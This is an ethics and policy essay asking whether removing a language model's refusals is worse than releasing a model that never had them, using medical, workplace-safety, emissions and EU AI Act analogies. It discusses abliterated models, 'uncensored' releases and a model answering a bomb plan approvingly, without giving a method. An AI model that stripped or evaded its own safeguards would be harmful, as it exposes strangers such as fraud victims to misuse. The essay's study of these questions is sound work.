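In 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. 1776 is the year of the American Declaration of Independence, and on the model card Perplexity describes the purpose as removing "Chinese Communist Party censorship". According to eWeek, Perplexity's experts identified about 300 sensitive topics that the original might have censored, and the company retrained the model to answer questions about them more openly. When asked about Taiwan and Nvidia, the new version discussed possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. Perplexity tested it on over 1,000 examples in several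 languages to see how often it still avoided questions, and reported that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as the original's.

People understood the release as Perplexity had presented it. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* repeats the description in its title, and Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* adds that the retraining focused mainly on China. It is natural to read the release as rejecting one government's control over what people may discuss and respecting users who want a straight answer. If Perplexity did it mostly for publicity, it deserves less credit, as Gibbard's tyrant does, but the act may be just as good.

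Suppose someone took the model that R1 1776 is based on, stripped out every refusal he could find, named the result Answers Anything, and listed a question about robbing pensioners among the sample prompts on its card. Both publishers would have altered another company's finished model, but only the second would be treating help for criminals as a selling point. The publisher of a base model that never had refusals could use the same name and card, and they would express the same thing. The difference in what R1 1776 and Answers Anything express is much greater than any difference between removing refusals and never adding them.

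The word "uncensored" can mislead, however. Calling a refusal censorship implies that it silences someone, which fits an evasion about Taiwan much better than a refusal to plan a fraud. People who release "uncensored" models apply the word to both. Perplexity also calls R1 1776 "uncensored" in its model card. The card reports no test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, so readers can't tell from it whether the retraining weakened those refusals too.

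The label "uncensored" may also express less than it seems to. Gero points out that social rules determine what a gesture conveys, so beckoning someone with the palm up is polite in most of the United States and disrespectful in China. Among people who download models, "uncensored" may now be an ordinary search term. A hobbyist who uses it to help people find his upload would then express little more than that the model doesn't refuse.

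A publisher also cannot cancel what a release expresses just by adding better words. Anderson and Pildes imagine a judge who tells a vicious criminal that his crime is horrific and that the state condemns him for it, then lets him go unpunished. The public would conclude that the judge didn't mean it. Hartford ends his instructions with "Enjoy responsibly" and a reminder that users are responsible for what they do. That is better than encouraging misuse, but it takes no effort and doesn't stop anyone. A publisher who delays a release to fix a dangerous fault gives much stronger evidence of concern.

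A model's output is poor evidence of its publisher's attitude. Samuel Hunter, who researches terrorism, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with something like "Oh, what a great idea". The person who removed the refusals didn't write that. The cheerful tone probably comes from the original developer, who trained the model to be friendly and relied on refusals to stop it from responding that way to bomb plans.

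### Removal that nobody sees

Suppose a novelist removes a model's refusals on her own laptop, tells nobody, and publishes no name or model card for the modified version. Whether she expresses anything by doing this depends on whether expression needs an audience.

Anderson and Pildes think a person can express something without meaning to communicate it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, although she doesn't want anyone to notice. Communicating an attitude also requires intending others to recognise it. The legal scholar Matthew Adler had criticised theories that evaluate laws by their linguistic meaning, and Anderson and Pildes replied that he had confused expression with communication. Adler answered that he had set out to discuss only linguistic meaning, and agreed that the two sides had "failed to join issue". If the argument from contempt were about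 linguistic meaning, it couldn't apply to the novelist, who isn't addressing anyone.

Hampton's view is harder to apply. *The Natural Meaning of Crime and Punishment* (2021) describes her as borrowing an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice to explain how crimes necessarily express a lowering of the victim's worth. Something has natural meaning if it is evidence of something else, as smoke is evidence of fire even if nobody sees it. But moral injury, understood as damage to people's acknowledgement of the victim's worth, seems to need somebody whose opinion could change.

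On Anderson and Pildes's view, then, the novelist's private removal expresses something, but nothing objectionable. She did it to finish a chapter. She hasn't ignored the pensioner's interests, because a model that stays on her laptop hardly affects them.

Suppose a man removes a model's refusals so that it will write abuse about his neighbour's religion, then reads the abuse, enjoys it and deletes it. He has expressed contempt for her, but it is less clear that he has wronged her, because an expressive harm requires that he treat her in some way, and he may have done nothing to her. Most of us would think worse of him without thinking he owed her an apology. He could also have got the same abuse from a model that never had refusals, so his contempt has little to do with the removal.

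Publishing a model is different because it exposes other people to a risk, and the publisher can treat them badly without their knowing about it. Neighbours who throw bottles onto your lawn while you are on holiday are rude even if a friend clears up before you get home. In the same way, a publisher can show disregard for a pensioner who never learns that the model exists.

### Wrong in itself, or only worse

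The fourth premise is that rejecting concern for people wrongs them whatever happens afterwards. Gero discusses a case that supports this. In 1963, Birmingham, Alabama, invoked an ordinance about parade permits against Martin Luther King's demonstrations. Under the American constitution the city had no power to take away King's freedom of speech, so its attempt was legally void. Gero argues that the city wronged him anyway, by denying the value that gave him this protection. Anderson and Pildes likewise think a government acts wrongly when it expresses contempt for some of its citizens, regardless of the further effects. They concede that pure cases are rare, because legislators with bad purposes normally want to achieve something.

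These examples involve governments, which have an authority over people that a hobbyist lacks. Racial segregation expressed contempt for black Americans and, as Anderson and Pildes argue, also made them a stigmatised caste. A hobbyist cannot change people's standing among their fellow citizens by uploading a model to Hugging Face.

Hampton's theory covers private wrongs, but it has trouble with wrongs that aren't aimed at anyone in particular. Dagger notes that tax evasion, shoplifting and speeding look more like free riding on other people's efforts than like attempts to demean them. Hampton answered that tax evasion is wrong because of what the free ride symbolises about the victims' worth. A critic could likewise argue that the remover treats his own convenience as more important than the pensioner's savings. But the company that wouldn't spend two weeks adding refusals does the same.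 If the theory applies to a remover who has never thought about pensioners, it also applies to the careless publisher of a base model, so it gives no reason to single out removal.

We can test what expression adds by considering a case without harm. Suppose someone removes the refusals from a model too weak to write a convincing email, and posts it with a model card mocking old people who fall for frauds. Nobody will lose any money. Posting it may still be wrong, as it would be wrong to put the same joke on a poster outside a care home. But the wrong is in the mockery, and they could have posted the same card with a model that never had refusals, or with no model at all.

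What a release expresses could therefore make it wrong by itself, though probably only when the publisher sets out to demean people. More often, it will make a release worse when its risk already makes it hard to justify. Even this is controversial, because Anderson and Pildes deny that we can add expressive and ordinary harms on one scale. On their view, a critic can't take £8,000 of expected fraud and add something for the insult. They think the publisher's attitude matters earlier, in deciding which reasons the publisher may act on at all. Scanlon would mostly treat the attitude as a matter of how much blame the publisher deserves.

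The role of expression is clearer after somebody has lost money. Anderson and Pildes observe that even token compensation can matter to people because it expresses recognition of their injury. A publisher whose model card joked about fraud would owe the pensioner that recognition as well as any money, and would owe her the same if its model had never had refusals.

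## How medicine and law compare removal with never providing

Doctors, factory managers and mechanics were deciding whether to remove protection or never provide it long before language models existed. If removal is worse in itself, the rules for these older cases should treat it more severely than never providing the same protection. Some do, but the people who made them may have had another reason, such as someone's existing duty to provide the protection.

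### Withdrawing and withholding treatment

A doctor can decline to put a dying patient on a ventilator, or start the ventilator and switch it off a week later. According to the equivalence thesis, the two don't differ morally in themselves, so whenever it is right to withhold a treatment, it is also right to withdraw it. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012), in *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care*, reported that ethical analyses, professional guidelines and legal decisions support the thesis but that most medical professionals disagree with it. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on severe brain injury, gives the usual argument for the thesis, which is that if a treatment isn't in the patient's interests, a doctor is equally justified in not starting it and in stopping it.

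When applied to a developer's own model, the thesis implies that removing refusals is morally equivalent to never adding them, as Persson and Savulescu's principle did. It doesn't imply that either is permissible, so someone who is sure that removal is wrong can accept the thesis and conclude that leaving refusals out is wrong too.

*On the ethics of withholding and withdrawing medical treatment* sets out the objection that a doctor who turns off the ventilator of a patient who can't breathe without it arguably causes the death, whereas a doctor who never starts the ventilator only refrains from intervening. McMahan would answer that the first doctor also only lets the patient die, because the ventilator was aid that she and her hospital were supplying.

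Sulmasy and Sugarman (1994), in *Are withholding and withdrawing therapy always morally equivalent?*, used a counterexample. Two children, Prima and Secunda, need a treatment that only one of them can have, and there is no good reason to prefer either. The doctors start treating Prima, and then the parents ask them to stop and treat Secunda instead. Sulmasy and Sugarman thought starting the treatment gives Prima a claim to it, as long as she still needs it and it works, so the doctors may not withdraw it now even though they could have withheld it from her at the start.

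Harris (1994), in a reply under the same title, argued that they had misunderstood the theory of entitlement they were using. On that theory, people's entitlement to something depends on how they came to have it, but whoever had it first doesn't automatically have the stronger claim. *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?* argues instead that the doctors should refuse the switch because they have already made a fair decision and shouldn't revise it unfairly. If the parents had asked earlier, following their preference would have been acceptable, though not ideal, because it was no more arbitrary than a coin toss. The paper suggests that, on this reading, the case may not count against the equivalence thesis.

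Doctors tend to accept a shortage of beds as a reason not to admit a patient to intensive care, but not as a reason to end treatment that has begun. Wilkinson and Savulescu weighed five arguments for this difference, found them weak, and thought that the difference leads to more deaths. Suppose one patient has a 5 per cent chance of surviving with the last bed and another has an 80 per cent chance. If they arrive together, the patient with the better chance gets the bed. If the other patient arrives an hour earlier and the doctors won't withdraw treatment, the chance of saving a life falls from 80 to 5 per cent, which means about three more deaths over four such cases.

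Doctors may be coming to accept, at least in some places, that withholding and withdrawing treatment are ethically equivalent. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, a recent survey about critically ill children, 89 per cent agreed that there is no ethical difference between the two. Only 78 per cent rejected the statement that withholding is more ethical, so some who endorsed equivalence were less sure of it when the question was worded differently.

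Critics reply that the thesis ignores how doctors work. Lars Ursin, for example, thinks that patients' autonomy and doctors' responsibility make stopping treatment morally different from not starting it. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, which defends the thesis against him, describes Paula, a baby born after a rapid labour at 23 weeks with about a 40 per cent chance of survival. Her doctors would have been willing not to resuscitate her if her parents had wished. If the labour was too quick for the parents to decide and the doctors began treatment, it is hard to see why its speed should deprive them of a choice they would otherwise have had.

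One practical argument for treating stopping a treatment as morally equivalent to not starting it also applies to developers. If stopping were much harder to justify, doctors would have a reason not to try treatments that might fail. Similarly, a rule that punished developers for removing refusals, but not for leaving them out, would give a cautious developer a reason never to add any. The argument doesn't extend to someone who removes refusals from another developer's model, because a rule against this wouldn't make adding refusals any riskier for the developer.

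Much of the rest of the medical debate applies poorly to software that can be copied. Prima's claim is controversial only because one child must go without, but nobody has to take refusals away from one person to give them to another. Doctors also withdraw treatment for the patient's sake, at her request, or to save someone else, but the pensioner gets nothing from the removal of refusals and nobody asked her about it.

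The equivalence thesis also compares two choices open to the same doctor. Nobody takes it to mean that a hospital visitor may unplug a patient whom the doctors could have left untreated. A critic of removal can fairly say that someone who removes a model's refusals is more like the visitor than the doctor. But a visitor who leaves the plug alone has done nothing to the patient, while someone who publishes a base model has still put a model online. So although unplugging the patient really does differ from leaving the plug alone, that difference doesn't match the one between publishing a model with its refusals removed and publishing a base model.

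In medicine, whether withdrawing treatment is wrong depends on what the doctor owes the patient. If she had a duty to treat, withholding and withdrawing treatment are both wrong. Sulmasy and Sugarman propose that starting treatment can also create a duty, so stopping may be wrong even if not starting would have been acceptable. Even if they are right, the doctor owes this duty to a patient who is receiving the treatment and would lose it.

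### Ohio and the missing guard

American employees who get hurt at work can usually claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, but in exchange they mostly can't sue their employers. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2745.01* (2005) lets them sue an employer who meant to injure someone. If an employer deliberately removes an equipment safety guard and an injury directly results, the court presumes that the employer removed it intending to injure, unless the employer produces evidence that it didn't. The section contains no such presumption against an employer who never fitted a guard.

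The presumption lets a jury treat an act as evidence of a state of mind, much as removal was evidence in the argument from notice that the remover knew about the danger. It doesn't make removal a worse wrong than an equally deliberate omission, though it may seem to draw the distinction that critics of refusal removal want. The inference is also fairly weak, since a manager who takes off a guard usually wants the work to go faster and would be glad if nobody got hurt.

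In *Hewitt v. L.E. Myers Co.*, the Supreme Court of Ohio had to decide what counts as removing a safety guard. Larry Hewitt, an apprentice electrical lineman, was working alone in a raised bucket without rubber gloves or sleeves when the wire in his hand touched a live line and burned him severely. He argued that his employer had in effect removed the gloves. Writing for the court, Lundberg Stratton (2012) rejected this argument because gloves are personal items that a worker controls, and failing to make him wear them isn't removing them. She held that an employer deliberately removes a guard when it decides to "lift, push aside, take off, or otherwise eliminate" it from the machine. She allowed that bypassing or disabling a guard may count too, and on that reading suppressing refusals inside a model's weights would presumably count.

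Two months earlier, an Ohio appeals court had considered whether an employer can "remove" a guard that was never installed. William Wineberry was sandblasting a bridge from a perch with no guardrails when, by his account, the scaffolding buckled and he fell. The trial court reasoned that an employer cannot remove a guard that was never there. Vukovich (2012), in *Wineberry v. N. Star Painting Co*, found this too narrow and held that failing to attach a guard the manufacturer supplied is also removal. For example, an employer might buy a machine that arrives partly assembled and leave its guard in the crate. Wineberry still lost, because there was no evidence that anyone had supplied guardrails for the perches or required them.

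The guard in the crate closely resembles the refusals that Hartford left out of his training data, and under Vukovich's reading, leaving them out would count as removal. It is unclear whether that reading still holds, because Lundberg Stratton cited the result in Wineberry's case without taking up the part about supplied guards, and her own definition concerns eliminating a guard from a machine.

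The Supreme Court returned to the question in August 2026. Jose Camara worked on a dairy farm with a sand spreader whose drive shaft turned 540 times a minute. The manufacturer had fitted two guards and a warning to keep them in place. In 2016 the farm had a pump replaced, which required removing one guard, and by the time Camara started work the next year, that guard and half of the other were gone. He testified that he raised this with one of the owners, who told him not to worry and to keep working. In 2019 the shaft caught his clothing and threw him over the tractor's far side, severely injuring both legs and a shoulder. A jury awarded him $1,934,000.

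An appeals court overturned the award because Camara hadn't shown that the farm also decided never to put the guards back. In *Camara v. Gill Dairy, L.L.C*, Brunner (2026) reversed that ruling for the Supreme Court, holding that the statute requires only deliberate removal. She sent the case back for the appeals court to consider the farm's remaining objections. She accepted that the presumption doesn't arise merely because an employer knows a guard is missing and does nothing. Kegler Brown, an Ohio law firm, reads the decision as preserving the distinction between removing a guard and failing to replace it.

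That line can favor the employer who showed less concern for his workers. Suppose one employer removes a guard to replace a pump and leaves it off for the afternoon. Another buys a second-hand spreader with no guard, hears from a worker that it is dangerous, and tells him every morning for two years to carry on. If somebody gets hurt, only the first employer faces the presumption, even though the second had hundreds of chances to fix the problem. The rule is easier to apply than a general inquiry into who cared about safety, and that may be enough to justify it in court, but it is a weak reason to think the first employer did something worse.

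The second employer may still have to pay. Ohio workers can claim for the violation of a specific safety requirement, as Hewitt did before settling. Such a claim depends on what the safety rules required, so an employer can be in breach without having removed anything. The Supreme Court of Ohio considered a claim of this kind in *State ex rel. Whirlpool Corp. v. Rice* (2026).

### California and the power press

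California's *Labor Code section 4558* (1982) allows the same claim against an employer for removing a guard from a power press as for failing to install one. A power press shapes material by forcing a die against it, and it can crush a worker's hand. An injured worker can sue over the employer's "knowing removal of, or knowing failure to install" a guard at the point where the press shapes the material. The employer must have specifically authorised the removal or failure to install, knowing that it would probably cause serious injury or death, and going along with it afterwards isn't enough. The California Civil Jury Instructions, which provide model wording for judges to read to juries, list "removal/failure to install" as alternatives within a single element of the claim.

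California's legislators seem to have thought that leaving a guard off is as bad as taking one off, but only when the manufacturer provided or required the guard and told the employer about it. The section defines failure to install in those terms. In both cases, an employer is liable only if there is proof that the manufacturer designed, installed, required or otherwise specified guards and that the employer knew this. Like Vukovich, the legislators were thinking about a guard left in the crate. The section doesn't cover an employer whose press came from a manufacturer that never specified any guard.

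Courts have read "guard" broadly. In *Bingham v. CTS Corp*, Gilbert (1991) held that it covers any apparatus or device that keeps a worker's hands out of the danger area while the press is running. A broad reading like that would suit refusals better than Ohio's, which is limited to devices that shield the operator, because a model's refusals mostly protect people other than its user.

If we apply the California section to the matched pair, the remover would face liability and the base publisher probably wouldn't. The original developer is the manufacturer that designed the guard, and the remover knows about the guard. The base publisher is its own manufacturer and specified no guard. This is weak support for treating removal as worse, because the same reasoning would excuse any company careless enough to build a dangerous machine without ever thinking about guards. However, the California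 Code of Regulations separately requires employers to provide and ensure the use of guards or similar devices for every operation on a power press, except where the opening is very small, whether or not the manufacturer thought of them.

The employer already has a duty to protect the worker's hands, and breaks it either by removing the guard or by never fitting one. The manufacturer's specification bears on the narrower question of when the worker may sue for more than ordinary compensation, because it shows that a suitable guard existed and that the employer had been told. The publisher of a base model in 2026 could hardly claim not to know that a suitable safeguard existed.

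Both states' rules also assume a single machine. When the farm took the guard off its spreader, Camara couldn't switch to an identical one that still had its guard. Uploading a model with its refusals removed is more like making the replica saws without guards, because the original stays as safe as before.

### Tampering with a vehicle's emissions controls

Vehicle pollution is closer to the matched pair in one respect, because the people who need protection are strangers who breathe the exhaust. The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, forbids anyone to remove or disable an emissions control fitted to meet the Act's rules. It also forbids selling parts whose main effect is to bypass such a control. Separately, manufacturers may not sell a new vehicle without a certificate that its type meets the standards.

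DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) gives two common examples of tampering: an electronic tuner that reprograms the vehicle's original software, and a kit for removing the filter that traps soot from a diesel engine. The tuner is a rather good analogue of refusal removal because it changes how a machine behaves without changing what it can do, and because owners usually want it when they find the emissions controls restrictive.

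Hartford compared his model to his car, which he said should do what he wants. But American law forbids him to remove the car's emissions controls, even if he owns it outright and drives it only on his own errands, because other people breathe the exhaust. The comparison supports restricting what owners do with their property when it affects strangers. It gives less support to restricting a novelist's private copy of a model, which has no such effect.

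The ban on selling parts is also relevant to people who publish tools for removing refusals. A company that sells a thousand tuners may never work on a customer's truck, yet the government has treated such sellers as more important targets than the drivers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina auto parts seller and its owner*, which announced one criminal sentence, a federal prosecutor warned that anyone thinking of selling or installing such devices was "on notice of the substantial costs of doing so".

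In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges over tampering with onboard diagnostic systems, the electronics that monitor a vehicle's emissions controls. E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* described this as a reversal of policy under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, and noted that the government may still seek civil penalties. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026), the department said it wanted to use resources efficiently and avoid overcriminalising environmental law. In March a court ended the probation of one convicted parts company, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's lawyers at Sidley (2026).

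The ban is still in force. The change is about which violations deserve prison or a criminal record, and a person can think tampering is wrong without thinking prosecutors should spend their time on it. Still, the change shows the risk of drawing moral conclusions from enforcement. The same tuner led to a criminal prosecution in 2025 and at most a civil penalty in 2026, though it polluted just as much in both years.

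The tampering ban depends on an earlier duty more openly than the workplace rules do, because it protects only controls that were fitted to meet a legal requirement. A driver who adds an extra filter and later takes it off hasn't broken the ban. Removal is wrong here, at least legally, because it undoes what the manufacturer had to provide. A manufacturer that never fits the required controls also breaks the law, and may do far more damage, since it sells every vehicle of that type with the fault.

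A mechanic who strips the emission controls from a truck leaves one fewer clean truck on the road. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the altered copy leaves the original intact, so he has in effect built a new dirty truck. The natural charge against him would be supplying a vehicle that doesn't meet the standard, which is a manufacturer's offence. The publisher of a model that never had refusals would face the same charge.

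### When nobody had to provide the protection

Removing a protection can be wrong even if nobody had a duty to provide it in the first place. The passer-by who sealed the cracked pipe had no duty to do so, but he would wrong the town by unsealing it. Woollard's donor may owe the villagers notice before he stops the payments they rely on. These duties come from other people's reliance, much as Sulmasy and Sugarman think that starting a treatment can create a duty to continue it.

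Removal can be wrong in two ways. It can break a duty to protect people, but then never providing the protection usually breaks the same duty. It can also take away protection that people were relying on, and then never providing it may not have been wrong. Only the second supports the claim that removing a model's refusals is worse than releasing a model that never had them.

An openly labelled copy doesn't fit the second description, because the original still refuses and nobody was relying on the copy. If the remover wronged the pensioner, they did so by supplying a dangerous tool to strangers, and any duty not to do that applies equally to the publisher of the base model.

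A legislature could require the original developers of powerful models to build in refusals, and forbid everyone else to remove them. Removing refusals would then be illegal, while releasing a small laboratory's model that never had them might not be. People generally have some moral reason to obey reasonable laws, so this would count against the remover, but only where such a law existed. Lawmakers would also need a reason for treating the two acts differently.

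### What AI rules require in 2026

The European Union has come closest to regulating people who modify models. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and makes it available in the EU. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, whether someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider depends mainly on how much computing the modification used. The modifier becomes a provider if that amount was more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

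Removing refusals takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model of a given size, the computing needed for training rises roughly in line with the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion words and word fragments, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach a third. Someone who retrains it on 50 million, a large set of questions and answers, uses 100,000 times less text than that. Direct edits to the weights usually take little computing as well.

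Someone who modifies a model and can't find out how much computing the original took uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^23 calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a hundred times that for the largest models. A common estimate for training is six calculations per parameter for each word or word fragment. Retraining a seven-billion-parameter model on 50 million words or fragments would therefore take about 2 × 10^18 calculations, roughly one 16,000th of the lower threshold.

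The Commission chose computing power as a sign that a modification had significantly changed the model's abilities, generality or risk. This is sensible for abilities, which usually take a lot of computing power to add, but not for refusal removal, which can raise the risk a great deal with very little. The guidelines describe the threshold as indicative, so the Commission could presumably disregard it in an extreme case, but a hobbyist who reads them today would reasonably conclude that he isn't a provider.

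In the matched pair, the company that published a base model without ever adding refusals usually has duties under the Act, if its model is large enough to count as general-purpose, while the person who stripped the refusals from another company's model probably has none. This is the opposite of Ohio's rule. The regulators wanted a small number of identifiable companies to supervise and found them by looking for large amounts of computing, so the difference has nothing to do with which act is worse.

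Those duties mostly don't include adding refusals. An ordinary provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model, unless it releases the model openly on free terms. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must assess and reduce serious risks to the public. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists training a model to refuse certain requests as one way to do this. A company that openly published such a model without refusals would have to explain what else it had done to reduce those risks, and few other measures keep working once people have downloaded the weights.

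In the United States, no federal statute requires a developer to train refusals into a model before publishing it. But the ordinary law on assisting fraud can apply both to someone who removes a model's refusals for a fraud ring and to a company that builds the ring a model without them.

If there is a legal duty to protect the public from a model's abilities, it falls mainly on the companies with the most powerful models, at the time of release. If such a company knows that strangers will remove its model's refusals within days, it can't treat those refusals as a complete answer to the risk. It is better to apply the prior duty to the company than to look for one in the remover's history, because the company can still decide not to release the model.

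### What hosting platforms allow

For most removers, the rules that matter day to day are those of the site where they upload. Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated models, so it evidently doesn't exclude a model just because someone removed its refusals. Uploaders can mark a model as not suitable for all audiences, and can require visitors to accept conditions or share contact details before downloading it. Removers and base publishers can both use these features, but neither feature stops someone who has downloaded the file from passing it on.

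A stricter platform could ban models whose refusals had been removed. Moderators could enforce this easily at first by searching for the word "abliterated" and comparing suspicious files with their originals, but uploaders would then stop using the word. The ban would also leave up every model that never had refusals, including the base publisher's model in the matched pair, so a fraudster would only have to search for one of those instead.

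A platform could instead ban models based on what they do. It might test each popular instruction-following model with a hundred harmful requests and restrict any that answered nearly all of them, regardless of who made the model or why it complies. This would cover both models in the matched pair. It would also cost more, and the platform would have to decide which requests are harmful enough to count. Hartford and Weidmann would object to the platform making that decision at all. The platform would also need a policy for raw base models, which researchers need but which may not answer test questions in the expected form.

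The two kinds of ban could sensibly work together. A platform with few moderators might use a model's history to decide which uploads to test first, since a file labelled as abliterated is much more likely to comply than one picked at random. The platform would then be treating removal as evidence, as Ohio's courts do. After testing, it would have no reason to treat a stripped model differently from a base publisher's model if both had answered the same 97 requests.
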